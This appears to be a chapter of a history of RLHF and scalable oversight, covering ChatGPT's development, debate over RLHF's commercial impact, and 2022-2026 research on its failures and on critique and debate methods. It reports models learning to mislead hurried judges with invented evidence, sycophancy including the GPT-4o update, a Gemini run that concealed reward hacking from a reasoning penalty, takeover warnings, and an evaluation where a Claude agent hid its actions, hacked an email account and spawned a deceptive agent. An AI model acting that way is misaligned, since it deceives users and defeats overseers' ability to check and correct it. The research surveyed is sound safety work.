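The team behind ChatGPT was even further removed from the amplification work. OpenAI co-founder John Schulman led the reinforcement learning team that developed it, according to Manke's interview with him for the University of California. He had previously worked on WebGPT, a model that answered questions by searching the web. In a 2024 interview with Patel, he said that people who ask questions always want to ask follow-ups, so the next version clearly had to be conversational.

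His team built the assistant on GPT-3.5, which finished training in early 2022. When the much stronger GPT-4 finished training that August, many of his colleagues forgot about chat for a while. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, recalled in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that the company had to pay about 200 people to test ChatGPT before its release. Brockman expected GPT-4 to be the breakthrough and saw the ChatGPT launch mainly as a way to prepare the computing infrastructure for it. Two months after the launch, UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users, and they could not recall a consumer internet service that had grown faster.

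OpenAI trained ChatGPT in almost the same way as InstructGPT (OpenAI, 2022). Contractors wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and they could consult model-written suggestions. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT data. Contractors also ranked alternative replies from conversations with the chatbot, and OpenAI used the rankings to train reward models. The company repeated the process several times.

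Schulman thought the chat format had made the labelers' work easier. Earlier models were supposed to complete a text in a helpful way, which confused both the models and the labelers. Most people already have some idea of how a helpful robot should behave in a conversation, so the labelers' feedback produced a more coherent character.

### Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta

RLHF at first spread largely with the people who had worked on it. Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, where researchers published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT. They collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and tested both a fixed dataset and one they kept updating with feedback on the newest models.

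At DeepMind, Irving worked on Sparrow, a chatbot introduced in September 2022. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* noted that Sparrow, like ChatGPT, had learned from human feedback, and that it could search the internet to check its information. DeepMind showed raters some of the evidence Sparrow found, which made its training a little closer to assisted oversight than ChatGPT's was.

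Meta had no such connection to the original team, and by the time it released Llama 2 in July 2023, RLHF no longer depended on a small group of researchers with a larger plan. The release included chat models trained with more than a million human comparisons and two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Anyone who accepted Meta's licence could download the chat models.

### What remained of the 2017 plan

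Christiano's 2017 cycle needed more than a reward and a person to supply it. InstructGPT and ChatGPT used its parts as follows:

| Part of the plan | Outcome | In the products |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | Kept | A reward model predicted how labelers would rank answers. |
| Human overseer | Kept, with changes | Contractors followed the company's instructions, and for most InstructGPT comparisons only one person gave a judgement. |
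| Robustness training | Mostly dropped | The KL penalty limited how far the policy could drift, and filters caught some bad outputs. Neither was meant to make the model safe on every input. |
| Amplified overseer | Dropped | ChatGPT's contractors could use a model's suggestions when writing conversations, but OpenAI described no such help for ranking replies. |
| Repeated rounds with a stronger overseer | Changed | OpenAI repeated the training on newer models, but with the same kind of overseer. |

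Anthropic did slightly more on robustness than Ouyang and colleagues. It asked contractors to provoke its models into harmful answers and then used the results in training, while Ouyang and colleagues only suggested something similar as future work. Anthropic's method still fell far short of the robustness that Christiano's plan called for.

### Why half the plan was enough for a product

Most of what customers wanted was easy to judge, since a contractor could read two stories, for example, and say which was better. Of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model, 45.6% asked the model to write something, such as a story about a bear who makes friends with a seal, and 11.2% asked for ideas. Chat made up 8.4%, rewriting 6.6% and summaries 4.2%.

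Ouyang and colleagues generally told labelers to skip evaluations for which they lacked the expertise. This makes sense for building a good general assistant, but it leaves the training data without the questions that amplification was designed to handle. For example, labelers would probably have skipped a request to check the load on a bridge joint.

Amplification was also less necessary as a source of ability. In Christiano's plan, the agents could keep improving only if the overseer did. GPT-3 had already acquired most of its abilities by predicting text. OpenAI described RLHF as a way to "unlock" them, because training with less than 2% of the computing and data used in pretraining could teach the model little new. The company could therefore make its next product more capable by training a larger model on more text, while the same contractors gave feedback.

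This arrangement works as long as the contractors can tell which answer is better. OpenAI warned at ChatGPT's launch that the model sometimes wrote plausible but wrong answers. It said this was hard to fix, partly because reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check answers against.

### Did RLHF make ChatGPT successful?

By early 2023, people in AI safety had been arguing for about two years over whether work on RLHF did harm by making AI more profitable. Christiano defended the work, arguing that RLHF was not yet very important to AI companies' income and that training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well.

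Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, found this hard to believe so soon after ChatGPT. He thought RLHF was about the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had led to around $10 billion of extra investment in AI, partly because it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and he credited RLHF with at least half of that effect.

Christiano replied that a chatbot trained to imitate good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. In his view, ChatGPT succeeded because OpenAI had designed it for conversation with ordinary users and made it easy for anyone to try. The public had also missed the progress since GPT-3, including a stronger underlying model, and noticed all of it at once.

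People at OpenAI partly supported this explanation. Leike said that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year before ChatGPT. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that he had kept waiting for a customer to build a good chatbot with them. Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI's own rules had long prohibited most interesting uses of chatbots, which may be why nobody had built one. But a third commenter had run small Turing tests on text-davinci-002 and found its dialogue unimpressive, whereas ChatGPT seemed much better on the day it came out.

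### Ten billion dollars, or a few weeks

Habryka supported his estimate with rough arithmetic. He guessed that total investment in AI was between $200 billion and $500 billion a year, that about half of this could vary from year to year, and that half of the variation depended on how well products did. That put the amount that depended on products at $50 billion to $125 billion. The $10 billion was 8% to 20% of that amount, which he thought was a reasonable share for the most successful AI product yet.

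Christiano had first objected that if people credited every important event this generously, the effects would add up to far more than the money at stake. He later pointed out that his objection had overlooked how independent effects partly cancel out. A hundred causes that each move investment up or down by $10 billion produce a typical swing of $100 billion, not $1 trillion. Once he understood how broadly Habryka was defining investment, he was willing to accept the $10 billion figure for ChatGPT.

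They still disagreed about what the money would do. Christiano estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought forward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, by one to four weeks. Habryka's estimate was closer to eight to sixteen weeks, because he expected more of this money than usual to go directly into building such systems. These figures are all guesses, but the disagreement was over weeks or months, not years.

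The two also disagreed about what would have happened if Christiano's team had never worked on RLHF. Christiano was confident that somebody else would have developed it once it mattered commercially, and named Schulman as a likely candidate. Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety, and might not have worked on it if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF would speed up commercialisation. He wanted examples from companies with no ties to the original team. Apart from Anthropic, which had many of the same people, he knew of none that had set up RLHF before ChatGPT. Meta adopted RLHF later in 2023, but that doesn't settle the matter, because ChatGPT had already shown that the method was commercially useful.

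Christiano also argued that holding back RLHF would not have gained much useful time, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and then invested more abruptly when they realized their mistake. The objection to his work that he found most compelling was that he could have worked on something else and let others develop RLHF when it became profitable. He had developed it early so that research on debate and task decomposition could begin, but those methods turned out to need much larger models.

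### Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003

One of the two OpenAI models had learned by imitation and the other through RLHF, so comparing them was a natural way to test Christiano's claim. He had seen direct comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference.

Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* reported some small tests. Scale supplied human feedback to OpenAI, so it had an interest in a good result. Both models sorted 250 Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses into positive, negative and neutral. When the request included four worked examples, the imitation model got 91.6% right and the RLHF model 87.2%, a difference of 11 reviews. Without examples, the RLHF model's accuracy was more than 30% higher than the imitation model's.

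This result partly supports both sides. RLHF had not made the model better at recognising an angry review, which fits Leike's remark about capability. But it had removed the need for examples, which hardly any of the people who tried ChatGPT that winter would have known to provide.

The RLHF model was also far better at rhyming, and it was wordier. Its summaries were about 65% longer than the other model's, and when Scale asked for a single sentence, it averaged 42 words compared with 23. OpenAI had found that ChatGPT's trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive, so part of the improvement in human ratings may have been due to length.

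The comparison has two other weaknesses. OpenAI said that models trained by the same method might have used different data, so something besides RLHF could explain the differences. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* also records Leike's statement that the highly rated answers used to train text-davinci-002 came from a mix of earlier models. If some of those models had gone through RLHF, text-davinci-002 was trained partly to imitate the results of RLHF, and the comparison understates RLHF's importance.

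### Sydney

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot, internally named Sydney, insulted and threatened some users. The writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka took this as evidence for his side, because a company that used the next best method had ended up with a product he considered economically unviable. He predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix it.

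One commenter agreed with Gwern that Microsoft had trained Sydney poorly, and thought that training it to imitate good answers could have worked much better. Sydney kept repeating itself, while text-davinci-002 and Google's chatbot LaMDA, both trained without RLHF, did not. Gwern added that Sydney could read web pages, and that users were planting text online for it to find. He also warned against relying on ordinary benchmarks, because two models with similar average scores can behave very differently when thousands of people are trying to provoke them. Another commenter suggested that RLHF might add little to a model's good answers but do much more to prevent bad ones, which matter a great deal to a company deciding whether to release a chatbot.

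Sydney was weaker evidence than it first seemed. Microsoft confirmed in March that Bing had been running an early version of GPT-4, so Sydney and ChatGPT had different underlying models as well as different training. Schulman later told Patel that OpenAI's first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 also produced "pretty unhinged outputs". OpenAI had trained those versions with all of its instruction-following methods, which he said were its main reinforcement learning effort at the time. He found it easier to get sensible behaviour from the models trained on chat.

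### Imitation against comparisons

InstructGPT had more training data than the model trained only on demonstrations, so its 73% win rate over that model is weaker evidence than it seems against Christiano's claim that imitation works nearly as well. The demonstration model learned from only 13,000 prompts, while InstructGPT also learned from 33,000 sets of rankings. The book project ran a fairer test, with equal numbers of labels, and the model trained partly on comparisons won there too.

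Two papers from Meta in 2023 gave conflicting answers. In *LIMA*, Chunting Zhou and colleagues trained a model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 carefully chosen questions and answers, with no RLHF. People judged its answers as good as or better than text-davinci-003's 65% of the time. The two systems had different underlying models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, but it does show that a model can learn to answer well from a small amount of excellent writing.

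The Llama 2 researchers, who published two months later, stopped collecting demonstrations after about 27,500 and focused on comparisons. Many of them had originally preferred demonstrations. They changed their minds because a model that imitates people also copies their weaker answers and can't write better than the best writer among them, whereas people can often recognise an answer better than any they could write.

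Schulman's opinion in 2024 was between Christiano's and Habryka's. He thought someone could have come fairly close to ChatGPT without reinforcement learning, but not with one round of training on human-written answers, however good, because a model has trouble matching text it might not have been able to produce itself. People would have had to correct the model's own answers and retrain it on the corrections several times, a process he described as looking "a bit more like RL".

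## 2022 to 2026: where human judgement failed in deployed models

Training a chatbot depends on people recognising a good answer, whether they write answers, correct them or compare them. The amplification program began with the prediction that a model trained on human approval will learn to look good wherever people can't check its work. In 2017 the best evidence for this was a simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. Once RLHF was in products used by hundreds of millions of people, researchers could test the prediction properly.

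### Three scores for one answer

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguished three scores an answer can have. The first is whether it is correct, which careful people can usually establish given enough time. The second is the rating a single person gives it in a few minutes. The third is the reward model's prediction of that rating, which is the only score the policy learns from.

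The reward model is at fault when its prediction differs from the human rating. This happened in 2020 with the garbled summary of the fridge complaint, and any reader could see the problem. When the rating itself is wrong, the raters who should notice the error are the ones making it.

Ratings can be wrong for two reasons. The rater may be unable to judge the answer, as with the bad joint in the bridge report, or the company may have asked the wrong person, given poor instructions or allowed too little time. The "smart copiers" of 2019 came from carelessly collected ratings, and better management of the labelers fixed them. Amplification is a remedy for raters who can't judge the answer, so failures caused by that inability are the strongest evidence for it.

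### Three minutes to check a long passage

Wen and colleagues tested the diagnosis most directly. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write short programs, then asked people to judge each model's outputs from before and after RLHF.

The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words. Each question had two possible answers, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. The judges were 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could see the passage but had only three minutes, so reading all of it would have required a speed of 1,250 words a minute. Ten students with Python programming experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes each and could run their own tests. Judges earned more when they were right, and they didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

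RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but it made people approve of them more. The last column of the table covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval, in points | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers that judges accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
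| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the middle row, the judges ended up wrong on 58.5% of the two-option questions, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

The judges tried no less hard after RLHF. They spent slightly longer on the programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the programs had become harder to read, and they passed the sort of test a person writes in a hurry. One incorrect program from the RLHF model passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's incorrect program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the judge's first test.

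The reading model got better at arguing for wrong answers after RLHF. Before, it sometimes began by defending one option and ended up defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. On a question about free access to academic journals, it made up a quotation full of economic statistics, and the judge cited those statistics as a reason to agree.

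Wen and colleagues also trained models on the correct answers instead of a stand-in for human approval. Those models did become more accurate, and they misled people far less often when they were wrong. So whether reinforcement learning caused the problem depended on what the reward measured.

The programming result is weaker evidence about human feedback than the table suggests, because the reward came from a program instead of a person. The program gave the model a point for passing the two simplest tests, a rule meant to imitate what students had done in a pilot study. It imitated the judges fairly well, since its verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with theirs, compared with 0.63 between two judges. The models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters.

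The reward model in the middle row learned from people who had no time limit, so haste can't be the whole explanation. Those people may have had blind spots of their own, or the reward model may have learned their judgements badly, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

One finding supports Wei Dai's doubts about inspecting an agent for hostile intent. A method that examines a model's internal activity had scored 99.3%, where guessing scores 50%, at detecting flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them. On the model trained with RLHF, it did little better than guessing.

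### Telling users what they want to hear

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of the truth, is the most studied fault attributed to human feedback. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. People and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

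A slight preference can have a large effect. Suppose raters choose the agreeable answer 55% of the time when two answers are otherwise equally good. A reward model that learns this exactly will score agreement about 0.2 points higher. With β at 0.1, the strength of the KL penalty that OpenAI used for news summaries in 2019, the best possible policy multiplies the odds of agreeing by

exp(0.2 / 0.1) ≈ 7.4.

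A model that used to agree half the time would then agree 88% of the time. This is an extreme case, because real training stops short of the best possible policy, but it shows how nearly neutral raters can produce a model that strongly favours agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that most of the evidence for such amplification is observational, and often doesn't show whether the reward, the training algorithm or both cause it.

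Human feedback can't be the only cause of sycophancy, because some models are sycophantic before they are trained on it. Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that large models already agreed with users' opinions after learning only to predict text, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. However, other researchers later found almost no sycophancy in OpenAI's untuned models.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, explain part of the disagreement. Most studies count how often a model changes its answer, which mixes up how strongly the user's claim moved the model with how firmly it held the answer. They measured the two separately. The gap is the model's lead for its own answer over the one the user suggests:

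gap = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer).

The push is how much that lead shrinks when the user makes the suggestion. If a model initially gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the suggested one 10%, its lead is about 2.1 in natural log units, and a push of 1 leaves its answer unchanged. If another model starts at 50% and 25%, its lead is only 0.7, and the same push changes its answer. Counting changed answers would make the second model look more sycophantic, although the suggestion moved both equally.

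Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of openly available models from different stages of training and found two behaviours with different origins. Every model that had only learned to predict text already deferred to claims in the question, and did so more when the claim came from a professor than from someone described as unreliable. Deferring more to professors is partly sensible, since they are more often right.

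The other behaviour was giving up a correct answer after the user replied, in effect, "Are you sure?" The text-prediction models mostly kept their answers. Every model with further training gave up correct answers more often than the model it came from, however certain it had been. The reply contains no new evidence, so the change is hard to defend.

This fits the diagnosis imperfectly, because some of the further-trained versions also gave way, even though they had only imitated written answers and had never learned from comparisons. Those written answers may have included some from models trained on approval, or the people who write example answers may just be polite.

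### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. Users complained that the chatbot praised any idea they had, even plainly harmful ones. Губайловский recounts in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* that the company admitted it had relied too heavily on users' momentary likes and dislikes, which taught the model to please people instead of helping them.

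In a more specific account in early May, OpenAI said it had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The usual tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good, but some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific pre-launch test for sycophancy, and it decided to trust the users' reaction.

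This is the clearest case of the predicted failure in a major product, because approval went up while the model got worse. But testers noticed the problem without help from an AI, and the public noticed within days. OpenAI gave this better source of judgement too little weight, so the failure came mostly from collecting judgements carelessly. A user who clicks a button after one flattering reply also can't easily tell that the model flatters everyone.

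### Strangers judge better than the person concerned

In March 2026, Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues at Stanford published a larger study in *Science*, covering 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. According to Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, people who read requests for personal advice told the writer that they had acted rightly 39% of the time. The models did so 49 percentage points more often on average. (English-language reports give the gap as "49% more often", which would be much smaller. Lee prefers percentage points because the most agreeable model reached 94%.)

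The researchers also collected about 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Most commenters on each post had said yes. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time. Earlier work by Cheng and colleagues, which *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026) summarises, found that models given both sides of a moral conflict told both parties they were right in about half of cases.

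In the experiments, with 2,405 participants, people who had one conversation with a sycophantic AI about a quarrel became surer that they were right and less willing to apologise. They also trusted the AI more and wanted to use it again. A company that trained a model on these users' ratings would reward the advice that made them worse at settling the quarrel.

Judging these posts doesn't take special skill, since unpaid Reddit commenters could do it. Unlike the person asking, they had no stake in the quarrel. So asking someone uninvolved can sometimes fix bad ratings.

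### How current models compare

Sycophancy has outlasted many other faults. Губайловский reports a Stanford study that tested 20 newer language models for 50 well-known quirks described in papers from 2022 to 2025. Nearly half of the quirks had practically disappeared, on average about 16 months after researchers first described them, and the newest models hardly ever cited papers that don't exist. Three faults had become worse, including agreeing with the user.

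In earlier studies that Yao and colleagues review, chat models dropped between 10% and 80% of their correct answers when the user objected, depending on the model and the wording. They dropped more when the user repeated the objection over many turns. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), AI judges rated ten models' replies to people describing conflicts. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM 5.1 and Doubao Seed 1.8 were among the most sycophantic, while Claude Opus 4.7, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.4 scored lower. Many of the models flattered people more about conflicts in their personal lives than about conflicts at work.

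*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026) reports more reassuring results. In an experiment with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision, AI advice on average moved people away from their initial leanings, a result most of the experts surveyed had not expected. The AI was measurably sycophantic, and increasing its sycophancy weakened the effect, but the useful information in its advice generally mattered more. Participants didn't prefer a more sycophantic AI, and leading models were not becoming more sycophantic over time.

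The last two findings conflict with the Stanford results. The settings may explain the disagreement over what users like, since a person choosing between options in an economics experiment has less pride at stake than one who has just fallen out with a friend. The disagreement over the trend may come from measurement. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) notes that researchers use "sycophancy" for several behaviours and mostly test models through APIs instead of the apps that people use. A model's ranking on one test is therefore a poor guide to its ranking on another. Several studies found that repeated objections lead models to change more answers, so that finding is more reliable than any model's ranking.

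### Penalising what a grader can see

A failure at Google had the same structure but involved no human feedback. Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and in one training run a penalty for taking shortcuts fell on the written reasoning by accident. (A shortcut here is a way to score well on a task without really doing it, which researchers call reward hacking.)

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training. Features of the solutions that go with hacking became 26% more common, so anyone who looked only at the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the penalty was working. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run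 where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

The run was small and not part of any product, but it suggests that the problem doesn't depend on human weakness. The penalty made the model say less about its shortcuts, yet it kept taking them. A grader with unlimited patience and no vanity can have the same trouble if it can't see part of what it is supposed to judge.

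### Christiano's warning

By November 2026 Christiano was applying the argument to training in general. He opened his Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems would be pursuing their own goals and people could no longer stop them. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

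Christiano's reason, according to Field (2026) in *'Sock puppets'*, was that training rewards a model for a high score and not for helping anyone, and that models are learning to game the grading. Field writes that Christiano and the lectures' host, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, regard RLHF as a "temporary band-aid". Christiano also said that AI systems can detect when someone is testing them, and that they already adjust to what the evaluator appears to be looking for, according to Gibbs (2026) in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*. If he is right, a good test result may show only how a model behaves during tests.

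Christiano's main example came from an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. To complete a challenge, an agent running Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the software's maintainer obstructed it, the agent hid what it had done, hacked the maintainer's email and created a second agent, which posed as a user and argued that the request was reasonable.

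The example is alarming, but it is evidence of a broader problem than the original diagnosis described. The agent was trying to finish a task and a person was in the way; it wasn't trying to earn a good rating from the maintainer. One evaluation also can't establish a probability of around 50%, which depends on how fast AI improves and how governments respond as well.

### How far better collection goes

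In his interview with Patel, Christiano said he thought better graders and fixes for reward hacking would keep helping for the next few generations of models.

The record supports him. OpenAI dealt with the GPT-4o problem by restoring an earlier version, and new models almost stopped inventing references even though nobody had built the amplification loop. Researchers have reduced sycophancy by adding training examples in which the user's opinion has no bearing on the right answer, or by subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes a stricter version, which finds the policy closest to the ordinary RLHF result that agrees with users no more than the model did before. The wide differences between companies' models also suggest that much depends on how carefully each company trains them.

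These repairs all need someone who can recognise the fault. Developers can penalise flattery because they recognise it, and they can count invented references by looking them up. Wen and colleagues needed an answer key to show that people were accepting wrong answers, and several readers with no time limit had produced one for the passages. In the other studies too, researchers could measure how often people were fooled only on tasks that somebody could judge, so this kind of research will miss any cases where models fool people on tasks that nobody can judge.

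The modest form of the diagnosis has therefore held up well. When a model learns from judges who are rushed, personally involved or unable to see part of the work, it can get better at satisfying them without getting better at the task. It is reasonable to extrapolate that this will also happen on work no careful person could check, but the recorded failures don't test that stronger claim. They also don't show that one remedy is better than the others. The readers who made the answer key, the testers whom OpenAI overruled and the strangers on Reddit were all better judges than the people whose approval counted, and they judged without a model's help.

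## 2022 to 2026: testing whether AI assistance improves human judgement

In *Our approach to alignment research* (August 2022), Leike, Schulman and their colleague Jeffrey Wu set out OpenAI's alignment strategy, which included giving its raters a model's help. They wrote that RLHF has a "fundamental limitation" because it assumes that people can accurately evaluate what a model does. People were still fairly good at this, and most tasks on OpenAI's API weren't hard to supervise. But a rater can't be expected to find every flaw in a large codebase or a scientific paper, and a model trained on that rater's judgements might learn to tell people what they want to hear. They wanted to get past this limit with recursive reward modelling, debate and iterated amplification.

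Recursive reward modelling was their main direction. They already had a model that summarised chapters to help people judge summaries of books, another that supported its answers with quotations from the web, and a third that criticised its own work. They also warned that an assistant's subtle biases could spread through everything it helped people judge.

They knew of no method that would keep working indefinitely as models improved. Their more modest goal was to build a system good enough to do alignment research itself, with people checking the results. This plan still depended on human judgement, but they expected research to be much easier to evaluate than to produce, especially if a model helped with the evaluation.

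### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a Superalignment team to pursue this plan, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The team would get 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured so far, and its goal was to solve the alignment of superintelligence within four years. In the AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike described scalable oversight as "a natural continuation" of RLHF. He didn't expect RLHF alone to be enough, because nobody could look through the work of a system equivalent to millions of researchers.

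The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, the company dissolved the team, and Leike joined Anthropic.

Much of the work on debate now takes place at Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. AISI's *Debate Sequence* explains that the institute's alignment team chose scalable oversight as its initial focus. Irving worked on debate at AISI and had moved to an organisation called Resolution by July 2026.

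### Ability or information

A rater may be unable to judge a footbridge design because they lack information, such as the drawings, or because they lack the ability to do the structural analysis. The theory behind amplification and debate is mainly about lack of ability, because a superhuman model's judges could have every document and still be unable to follow the work.

A judge's lack of information is much easier to study than a lack of ability. Researchers can hide a text from the judge and ask questions whose answers they know, as Ought did with film reviews in 2020. Such an experiment can show that a method passes on facts reliably, but it may not show much about how to judge work that is too difficult for the judge.

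### Finding flaws in summaries

In OpenAI's first experiment with critiques, the labelers had all the information they needed. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to point out flaws in summaries of one aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story. Labelers then listed every flaw they could find in a summary, alone or with eight of the model's critiques. The passages were roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words long, and there was no time limit.

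Labelers who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws. Some of these might not have been real flaws, so the researchers also asked people to write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Labelers found the planted flaw 27% of the time without assistance and 45% of the time with it. The people who wrote these summaries judged 73% of the unassisted labelers' criticisms valid and 71% of the assisted labelers', so the extra criticisms were about as likely to be valid as the rest.

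These labelers didn't obviously lack ability either, since the task was ordinary reading comprehension. The researchers had told them to read only as much of the passage as they needed, and described the result as using models to make labelers more careful. More careful labelers are useful to a company that collects ratings, but the result doesn't show that help from a model lets people judge work otherwise beyond them. Saunders and colleagues had first tried a task based on comparing answers, which is what RLHF needs, and found it harder to work with.

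The models could sometimes detect a flawed answer but couldn't explain the flaw, and the researchers saw no clear sign that this gap was closing in larger models. This was discouraging for recursive reward modelling, because an assistant with the same problem might detect that a bridge design is unsafe without being able to show the overseer the bad joint.

### Finding bugs in code

Two years later, members of the Superalignment team tried a harder task. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to find bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs and describe each one, which made it easier for the contractors to tell which critiques had found a real problem. The rest of the training was ordinary RLHF, with contractors rating the critiques.

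The researchers compared CriticGPT with contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each example. CriticGPT still caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did. For bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough critiques than those working alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did.

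CriticGPT could also find problems outside code. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a labeler had rated "flawless". In 24% of the cases where it flagged a problem, a person who read the critique agreed that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, a second labeler gave substantially lower ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison somewhat exaggerates how much the critiques helped, because the 24% figure covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged.

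McAleese and colleagues also examined why the human reviewers had missed so much. The main reason was that their reviews were shorter and made fewer points. The next was missing knowledge, for example of a particular Python library, followed by the difficulty of the bugs. Much of CriticGPT's advantage therefore came from thoroughness, although the reviewers also lacked some ability.

Finding more bugs doesn't necessarily make someone a better judge, since a reviewer who objects to every line will catch every bug. Leike described a more direct test in the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, after he had left OpenAI. Reviewers judged whether a program was correct without running it, and the researchers checked their answers against test cases. Reviewers with a critic's help did slightly better on average, but the difference could have been noise, and Leike considered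 the result inconclusive.

McAleese and colleagues didn't train a new version of ChatGPT on the assisted reviewers' judgements, because running RLHF both with and without critiques would have been too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model, but acknowledged that a critic could introduce consistent biases, which the model might then learn through RLHF.

Leike's team had also investigated whether a better judge was needed at all, since a strong model might work out what a weak judge was trying to reward and ignore the judge's mistakes. To test this, they had small language models label training data for much larger ones. The large models clearly outperformed the small ones on a range of language tasks, but only slightly at predicting which answer people would prefer. Leike considered this some evidence that RLHF won't keep working once people are much weaker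 than the models they judge, although he noted that people differ from small language models.

### Debate about a story the judge can't see

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) hid a text from the judge, as Ought had done. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo read the text, a science-fiction story of about 5,000 words, and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge saw three rounds of arguments and could trust quotations that a program had checked against the story. Some judges were language models and others were people, 21 of whom had passed a training and selection process.

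The researchers compared debate with guessing and with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single model, the consultant, that argues for one of the answers. The consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time.

| What the judge had | Model judges correct | Human judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| A consultant | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |
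| The whole story | 93% | at least 89% (estimated from an earlier study) |

People who watched a debate did nearly as well as people who could read the story. Unlike Ought's experts, these debaters could explain what was wrong with an opponent's evidence.

Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive, for instance by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and choosing the one another model rated most convincing. More persuasive consultants made judges less accurate, which fits the later finding that RLHF can teach a model to argue better for wrong answers. In debate, however, greater persuasiveness made judges more accurate, because it helped the debater with the correct answer more than its opponent.

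This supports the central hope of debate, that the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood. But the judges lacked only information, and Khan and colleagues described them as equal to the debaters in other abilities. Any of the human judges could probably have answered the questions after reading the story for an hour.

### Debate when nothing is hidden

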